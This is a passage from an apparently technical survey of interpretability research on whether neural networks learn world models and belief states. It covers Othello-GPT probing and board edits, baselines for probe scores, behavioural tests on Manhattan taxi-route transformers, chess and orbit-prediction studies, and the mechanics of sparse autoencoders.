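The result does not depend on the transformer architecture. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found the predicted geometry in transformers and in three kinds of recurrent network. Two of the processes it tested cannot be generated by any HMM with finitely many states, but a short list of numbers still summarises everything their past reveals about their future. The trained networks represented these numbers linearly, while networks with random weights did not. This rules out the explanation that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about, that the same structure would appear in an untrained network.

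Belief states quickly become too large to represent in full as a process gets more complicated. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of their hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations.

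When the researchers randomly replaced some of the tokens, the five processes were no longer independent to an observer, and tracking them separately lost information. The networks still tracked them separately at first, then added dimensions later in training where this lost a lot of information. A real network's representation may therefore be a simplified version of the ideal belief state, particularly if training ends early. In these processes, each part of the belief state corresponded to its own next-token probabilities, so the experiment did not repeat the Random-Random-XOR test.

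Ray, Riechers and Shai ran a test of that kind in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*. Each sequence came from one of two different Mess3 processes, and the network had to infer which. The belief states vary in five dimensions, but the probabilities of three tokens vary in only two, so many different belief states give similar predictions. A linear map from the trained network's activations recovered the belief states with an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences. The R² for an untrained network was 0.45, so a fair amount is decodable without any learning. Ray and colleagues also report that the geometry is clearest when training starts from small weights, which suggests that the training set-up may affect how linear the geometry is.

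### Language models and natural text

For models trained on ordinary text, the closest equivalent is to put sequences from a synthetic process in the prompt. Li, Zheng and colleagues repeated an experiment by Balcells and colleagues, giving Qwen language models with up to 4 billion parameters long sequences from HMMs that the models had never seen. Probes recovered the belief states from the residual stream, including the parts that make no difference to the next token. This held for both the original models and versions further trained as assistants. The Random-Random-XOR finding therefore extends to pretrained language models, at least when they read artificial sequences.

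In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with about a billion parameters a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. As the mean varied, the model's activations followed a curve, so a single straight direction did not describe them well. The researchers then tried to move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 towards 700. Adding a fixed steering vector moved the mean but made the predicted spread far too wide along the way. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to its correct value. These interventions show that changing the representation changes the prediction, but they do not test distinctions that make no difference to the next token.

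Natural text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to generated text. A Gemma model generated ordinary text while a hidden process steered it along one of eight SAE directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the process usually kept the same direction but occasionally moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

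The best layer's activations predicted the correct belief states with an R² of 0.49. A probe on that layer correctly identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the Gemma model's probabilities. But a control network trained on text whose hidden process could jump to any direction reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test text. Most of the match therefore comes from recognising the current direction in recent words, and only a small part from learning the order of the ring.

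The evidence is weaker still when no variable has been planted. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as belief states over a few possibilities would, and found 13 candidates. Features that each cover a different kind of text can also produce such a shape, so Levinson tested whether position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

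The steering results were less conclusive, since the random groups often scored as well as the real ones. Only one candidate both passed the prediction test and had a higher steering score than every random group. It seemed to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

Even when a language model tracks a hidden quantity, it may not do so as an ideal observer would. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Answer, Different Future*, using a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts by treating all biases as equally likely and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is ½ both after one head in two tosses and after twenty in forty. One more head raises it to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second, where the observer had already seen more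 tosses.

The researchers gave nine language models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, and measured how far new tosses shifted the models' estimates. An ideal observer would give the old evidence the weight of 64 new tosses in both cases. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when they saw the record and 9 to 151 when they saw the summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both formats.

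Steering produced a similar mismatch. In two models with 8 billion parameters, a steering vector could produce the same estimate as a record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses then erased the vector's effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. A researcher who checked only the model's answer before the new tosses would have wrongly concluded that steering had given it the same belief as the record.

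## What a probe on Othello shows beyond the moves themselves

A game of Othello also has a hidden state, the board, but it is simpler than that of a hidden Markov model because the rules and the list of moves determine it exactly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

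Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times.

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and the network is never told which squares are neighbours. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

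To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the network could not have been repeating games from its training data. This behavioural test did not show how the network found the legal moves.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer of the model. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer.

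*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe with a hidden layer might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. The control with an untrained network counts against this. The same kind of probe was wrong there on about 26% of squares, hardly better than a linear probe. If it could work out the board from any record of the moves, it should have done better.

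### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

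A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

c = s × p,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add s and p in some proportion, and no weighted sum equals their product in all four cases. So even if the network represents both s and p along straight lines, a linear probe for black and white fails. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

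### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They made this change at the last position, in a middle layer and every later one, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them.

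The predictions differed from the edited board's legal moves by an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited boards, so the network could not simply have switched to a similar game from its training data. In these cases, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

With the relative labels, Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single vector, the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction, to the residual stream. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc just as reliably. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed several squares at once and still got almost no errors. They also found that the 192 directions, three for each square, can be built from a smaller set of vectors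 for squares and colours.

The list of moves stayed the same in all these experiments, so the altered activations must have caused the new predictions. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may not always work out the board first. Editing the activations still worked in this half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

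### How much the moves give away

One objection to the probing results is that the input moves already reveal much of the board. A square is occupied if its token has appeared, and since players usually alternate, the token's place in the list of moves shows who put the disc there. A probe could therefore get many squares right even if the network did little more than copy the list into its activations.

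In terms of information, the moves reveal the whole board. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. If activations h are computed from an input x, then for any target T,

I(h; T) ≤ I(x; T).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because anyone who has x can calculate h and make the same prediction from it. In Othello, x determines the board completely, so no network, trained or untrained, can add information about the board.

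A network can put the information in its input into a form that a simple probe can read. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes this point about BERT, whose vectors contain the same information about any task as the original sentence but are much more useful in practice. The interesting claim about Othello-GPT is therefore that the board is easier to read from its activations than from the moves. Saying that the network "contains information about the board" is trivial, because the moves do too.

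Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) build this comparison into their definitions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, and "emergent" only if no such function can also read it from the output. If one can read it from the output, the task itself may have forced the network to represent it, as when a network trained to classify sentiment represents sentiment.

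### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison with the input into a scale for probe scores. The researcher first chooses a limited description O of the input, which leaves out the computation in question. The *floor* is the best score that anyone could achieve from O alone, and the *ceiling* is the best score from the full input. For a numerical target scored by R²,

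floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The difference between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A U of 0 means the probe did no better than the limited description, and a U of 1 means it reached the ceiling. For categorical targets, accuracy replaces R². When the floor can't be calculated exactly, Garg estimates it by training several kinds of model on O.

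The ceiling matters because a probe's R² can fall when the data reveal less, even if the network's representation has not deteriorated. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of one effect. Each study's weight depends partly on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the network has to infer. On noisier data, the R² of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose slightly, from 0.01 to 0.09. U was 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the network was still recovering about the same share of what the data revealed.

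### The Othello probes against their floor

For Othello, the ceiling on accuracy is exactly 1. Garg's strongest baseline records whether anyone has played on a square, who did, and how long ago, but does not simulate flips. It identifies every empty square (46% of the total) and gets about 64% of the occupied ones right, for an overall accuracy of 0.80.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
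| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

For the first row, U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The probe's accuracy of 0.74 is higher than the 0.46 from always answering "empty", but lower than the 0.80 from a record of who placed each disc. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the network computes any flips.

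Some of that gap arises because the baseline used a more powerful kind of model than the probe. When both were linear, the floor was 0.76 and U was −0.07. Garg also trained a linear probe on the activations and the move record together, and it was no more accurate than one trained on the move record alone.

With the relative labels, the same addition raised the accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap to perfect accuracy (calculated from unrounded scores), and flips account for that entire gap. The network must have done most of the computation needed to track flips, because a linear probe given only the record of placements could not track them.

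The U of 0.45 for the non-linear probe probably understates what the network represents, because Garg trained the probe on only about 4,700 positions per square. The original probes reached about 98% accuracy, which would give a U of roughly 0.9 against the same floor.

Another way to separate the board from the moves is to change the rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses variants of the game in which the same list of moves leads to different boards. A record of who placed each disc is the same under each set of rules, so it can't explain how a probe tells the boards apart.

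An input baseline would also help interpret newer results on Othello-GPT. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can distinguish legal from illegal moves. They also built a detector that needs no labels and measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

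The detector reached only about 60% for moves onto occupied squares, though a simple search for repeated tokens would catch them all. The four starting squares have no tokens, so every move onto an occupied square repeats an earlier token. For moves onto empty squares that trap nothing, the detector reached about 76%. This result is more interesting because recognising those moves requires knowing the colours on the board.

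### Places, truth and users

Garg applied the same test to three well-known sets of probes on Llama-2 models. The floors came from short sequences of letters or words in the text, without any language model. The ceiling is unknown in these cases, so the calculation uses 1. The values of U are approximate because this ceiling can make a positive U too low, and a floor that misses a useful cue makes U too high.

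| Target | Floor | Published probes | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 and 0.86 | 0.63 and 0.75 |
| Coordinates of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
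| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

Where there are two values, the second is for a larger model. Scores for places are R², and the others are accuracies.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that the models represent where places are. Spelling alone predicts a good deal about location, since some names include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". But the probes for world and US places predict location much better than spelling does, so those results still support the claim. The New York City results don't, because the names there contain borough names and numbers that predict location about as well as the probes do.

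When a probe for a city's coordinates outperforms a baseline that sees only the input, the result means something different than it does in Othello. A city's coordinates can't be calculated from its name, so the probe's advantage includes facts the model learned in training as well as anything it computes from the text.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. For statements that one number is larger than another, the words alone predict the answer with 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on these proves little. Testing it on a different kind of statement is more informative. Garg trained a text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where it did no better than chance. The published probes scored 0.97, so wording can't explain their result.

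Other transfers went badly. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because cues such as a larger first number meant the opposite answer. On this transfer, the published probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned something closer to the order of the numbers than to truth. The evidence for a truth direction therefore depends on the statements used to train the probe.

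Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, from Chen and colleagues (2024), fared worst. Their accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for a classifier given only the words of the conversation. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the attributes were obvious from the text. When the text classifier was trained on one model's conversations and tested on the other's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had relied partly on each model's writing style.

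The model may still have a representation of its user. The score was already so close to the maximum that even a perfect representation could hardly have raised it. A better test would need conversations that don't reveal the answer.

### Choosing a floor

The floor depends on what information the baseline uses. If the Othello baseline uses only the move number and the square's position, the floor is 0.62, and the black-and-white linear probe, with an accuracy of 0.74, recovers 33% of the headroom. Adding information about the last four moves to the baseline reduces this share to 24%, and adding the full record of placements takes it below zero. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe scores and, if there is no obvious choice, reporting several.

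A baseline that approximated flips with rules of thumb would lower U further, even for the relative labels. If the network used the same rules of thumb, U could fall to zero even though the network was tracking the board. The floor for places, by contrast, is too low because it covers only spelling. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of geography. A baseline with access to these counts would show how much the language model adds to them.

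Headroom also doesn't show whether the network uses what a probe finds. Chen and colleagues steered the model's answers with one set of their probes, all of which scored below the floor. In Othello, the evidence that the network uses what the probe finds comes from the edits. Interventions are likewise needed to find out how far a language model relies on the directions that truth probes find.

### Comparing networks with one another

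In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for evidence that doesn't depend on probes, which they argue can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a representation is organised as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6%.

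The researchers then learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how closely the two matched. One version used matching positions from the same games, and the other inferred the correspondence without paired examples. The match was close, with accuracy of up to 99% in the second version. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

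The comparison makes it unlikely that the findings are specific to one architecture. But all the models received the same moves and learned to predict the same legal continuations, and a transformer prepares its prediction in the final layer. Their final-layer activations could match for that reason alone, so the comparison also needs a baseline. The board edits remain better evidence that a network uses a representation of the board, although they test one position at a time and don't show whether the network responds the same way to different move sequences that lead to the same board.

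## Taxi routes predicted from an incoherent map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents behavioural tests of whether a network treats different sequences alike when they lead to the same state. The paper applies these tests to transformers that were trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and had done well on both a location probe and a standard behavioural test.

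### States and continuations

The tests apply to any domain that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. It has a finite number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and token. Some tokens may not be allowed in a given state, and a sequence is valid if each token is allowed in the state where it occurs. For a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and most tokens are compass directions such as N or SW. A direction is valid if a street leaves the intersection that way.

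The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two states of an automaton without redundant states, at least one continuation is valid from one state and invalid from the other. That continuation may be long. Belief states differ in a similar way, but in the probability of continuations rather than their validity.

Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A column is a valid move as long as it has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, the model's moves are valid in more than 99% of states.

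Two boards might differ only in the first column, which holds three discs on one board and four on the other. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal on one board but not the other is dropping 997 discs into that column, because only the board with three discs has room for them all. A test of single moves would almost never detect the difference.

A model that accepted exactly the valid tokens after every possible sequence would have recovered the automaton. The Connect-4 example shows that a model can come very close to this standard on single tokens and still be far from recovering the automaton.

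### Compression and distinction

The new tests compare which continuations a model accepts after two different sequences. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each token a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%.

*Sequence compression* compares two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one intersection with the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one route and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 if it rejects any.

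*Sequence distinction* uses two sequences that lead to different states. Let D be the set of continuations acceptable after the first sequence but not the second, and B the shortest of these, meaning those that separate the two only at their last token. Both sets have a true version, from the automaton, and a version from the model. Then

recall = |B_true ∩ D_model| / |B_true|

precision = |B_model ∩ D_true| / |B_model|.

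Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The uninformed Connect-4 model accepts every move after every sequence, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is 0.

### The Manhattan results

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and the turns between them. One network, with 89 million parameters, learned from 2.9 million shortest paths between real pickup and drop-off points. Another, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned from 91 million random walks.

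| Network | Valid next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-paths network failed the compression test for 90% of states, and the random-walks network failed it for half, although the first two columns suggest that both track the taxi's position almost perfectly. The shortest-paths network failed this often even though it found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. When the researchers compared only single next turns, the random-walks network's compression score was 100%, so its failures appear only in longer continuations.

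The scores depend on the threshold. Lowering it to one in a million raises the random-walks network's compression score to 0.99 but reduces its distinction recall to 0.11. Raising it to 10% keeps recall at 1.00 but lowers compression to 0.16. None of the thresholds that Vafa and colleagues tried gave good results on every measure.

They also tested the networks on detours. As a network generated a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random valid one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

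| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Shortest paths in the training data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of rides. The fall from 0.99 to 0.69 is consistent with a single detour usually ruining a ride. This network was trained only on shortest paths. The location probe's accuracy of 0.91 was measured on ordinary routes and did not reveal the problem with detours.

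Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route contained an invalid turn. The random-walks network's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

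### Two Othello networks that older tests rate alike

The same tests give different results for two Othello networks from the original study by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, although both networks do well on next-move tests and board probes. One learned from synthetic games of random legal moves, and the other from championship games.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 1% detours | Valid games with 10% detours |
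|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Without detours, both networks produced valid games every time. Championship players rarely make bad moves, so a network can predict their games well without learning what is legal in the positions that bad moves lead to. Random games include many such positions, just as random walks include routes that sensible drivers would avoid.

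### The map inside the random-walks network

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walks network, although the reconstructed map had suggested that the network had learned the streets badly.

The direction u_v for an intersection v is the average activation from rides that had reached v, minus the average over all intersections. At layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

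To test whether the network uses them, the researchers chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the layer-11 activations to

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right at T. It did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit. The network also represents streets. When the researchers added an intersection's direction and then fed in a valid turn, the direction for the correct next intersection strengthened most for 77% of streets.

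Beckmann and colleagues trace the invalid turns to errors about the taxi's position. The directions that represent more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. On long rides, when the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and noise increases. Another intersection's direction can then promote a turn that is valid at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Such situations make up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map. The network's errors are therefore not random, which explains why random errors produced a better map.

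Despite its name, the compression test detected errors that the network made while continuing from an intersection it had represented correctly. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and in every pair could decode the correct shared intersection from the activations after both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes the same lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the intersection could still be decoded almost every time.

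Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an invalid turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This repair was incomplete, so position errors may not be the whole explanation.

The shortest-paths network seems to have a much worse internal map than the random-walks network. Its activations identified the position with at least 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections, and a probe for the next intersection was right for 24% of streets. The earlier probe's 0.91 is not directly comparable because it is averaged over ride positions, so busy intersections can dominate it. "Incoherent map" is a reasonable description of the shortest-paths network, but not of the random-walks one.

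The disagreement is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered the automaton only if it accepts exactly the valid sequences, and the random-walks network fails that test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead define a world model by a network's internals. They point out that a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. The taxi network, in contrast, has a usable map but behaves unreliably. People need the behavioural result when deciding whether to rely on the network's directions, and need to know about the map when trying to repair it.

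Different training can also make the behaviour more reliable. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports results for new transformers trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With ordinary training, compression was 0.65, and 85% of rides were valid when random detours were made at 75% of turns. Compression rose to 0.71 and valid rides to 95% when the transformer was also trained to make its next final-layer vector predictable from the current one and the next token. This extra objective favours final-layer vectors that keep distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

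### Choosing harder inputs

Chess networks show how much a behavioural result depends on the test inputs. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The researchers then had each network play black against programs that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply.

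A network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random. The rate fell to 52% against an opponent that, like the adversarial detours in the taxi study, always chose the move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. It was 97% against the strongest opponent, which looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the network assigned the highest probability to an illegal reply.

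A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, because the strongest opponent succeeded in just under 40% of games. But when the games began with 60 random legal moves instead of a human opening, that figure rose to 86%. Testing only familiar openings would have overestimated how well the network had learned the rules.

When a network made an illegal move, probes could often recover a board on which that move was illegal. In one test on the network trained on random games, only 14% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of their networks. But their evidence comes from the final layer, and they did not edit the board in earlier layers as the Othello studies did. A network might use a board representation in an earlier layer and still produce a wrong move, as the taxi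 network does with positions.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Compression and distinction both test a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes many copies of the network on small artificial datasets and compares the copies' outputs. Despite its name, it does not read activations.

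In the Othello version, each board receives a random label of 0 or 1. A copy of the network learns from 100 labelled move sequences, D, and then predicts labels for others. If m_D(x) is its prediction for sequence x, the two measures are

- *respecting state*: the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same board
- *distinguishing state*: one minus that probability when x and x′ lead to different boards.

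The scores are rescaled so that 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello and then fine-tuned scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer fine-tuned in the same way scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not increased the network's tendency to generalise by board.

The trained network tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal moves. It may never have learned to tell such boards apart, or it may have represented them similarly but distinguishably. The taxi network represents intersections with the same valid turns this way, using similar directions that can still be told apart. Such similarity could lead a fine-tuned network to treat two states alike even if it can separate them.

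The planetary experiment used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits data, to summarise the predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law on every sample, so the method was capable of finding it.

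Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the coordinates were fed into the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated before training. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

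Liu and colleagues gave new transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to their inputs during training. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use:

| Positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A network given a long history of positions appears to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. A network given only two positions represents the force more accurately but predicts less well. Testing only for Newton's law would therefore have ranked the better predictor lower.

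These results show what is decodable, not what the networks use. The force result is also less surprising than it looks. For short time steps Δt, the next position is roughly

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + (Δt)² × acceleration.

A network that stores the two positions and accurately predicts the next one therefore contains most of what a linear probe needs to recover the force. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the task may have required this representation.

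### When the true model is unknown

All these tests require the researcher to know or guess the true model. Compression and distinction, as Vafa and colleagues define them, need a known finite automaton. The chess method works for more complicated rules but still needs a way to check whether each move is legal. The inductive bias probe needs someone to propose a set of states, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper. Looking inside the network has the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues needed the real map to label activations by intersection, and Liu and colleagues had to think of ellipses before they could probe for them.

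One response is to test several accounts of what the network learned. A poor result for Newtonian states counts against one of them, and researchers can then try Kepler's, as Vafa and colleagues tried legal moves as an alternative to full boards.

Another is to use partial knowledge, since a compression test needs only pairs of inputs that should be equivalent, not a complete theory of the domain. Vafa and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues in which language models gave inconsistent predictions about the same molecule written in different notations. Chemists can tell that two notations describe the same molecule without being able to predict everything about it. But consistency alone is a weak result, since the Connect-4 model that ignored the board was perfectly consistent. To show that a network also separates inputs that differ, researchers need to know at least some of the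 consequences of those differences.

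## What triggers a sparse autoencoder feature and what the feature does

In the Othello and taxi experiments, researchers knew which states to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without a predefined list of states, and people usually name each feature from the texts that activate it most. Those texts show which inputs activate the feature, so the name may not describe how the feature affects the network's output.

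### How an SAE reads and writes activations

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations z. Its decoder then uses z to rebuild h as closely as it can:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec. The function σ turns most entries of z into zeros. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it keeps a value only if the value reaches a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature. The training objective is to minimise

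‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active features, and the constant λ sets how strongly training favours using only a few of them. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead.

Each feature i therefore has two vectors. Its encoder weights determine which activations make it active, and its decoder direction d_i is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. The training objective compares ĥ only with h, without running the rest of the network, g, so it doesn't measure how d_i affects the output.

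To steer with the feature, a researcher fixes z_i at a chosen value α, decodes the edited list and adds back h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The result is

h′ = h + (α − z_i) d_i,

which is ordinary steering along the direction d_i. If the researcher leaves out h − ĥ, the measured effect mixes the edit with the SAE's reconstruction error, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

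### Names from the texts that activate a feature

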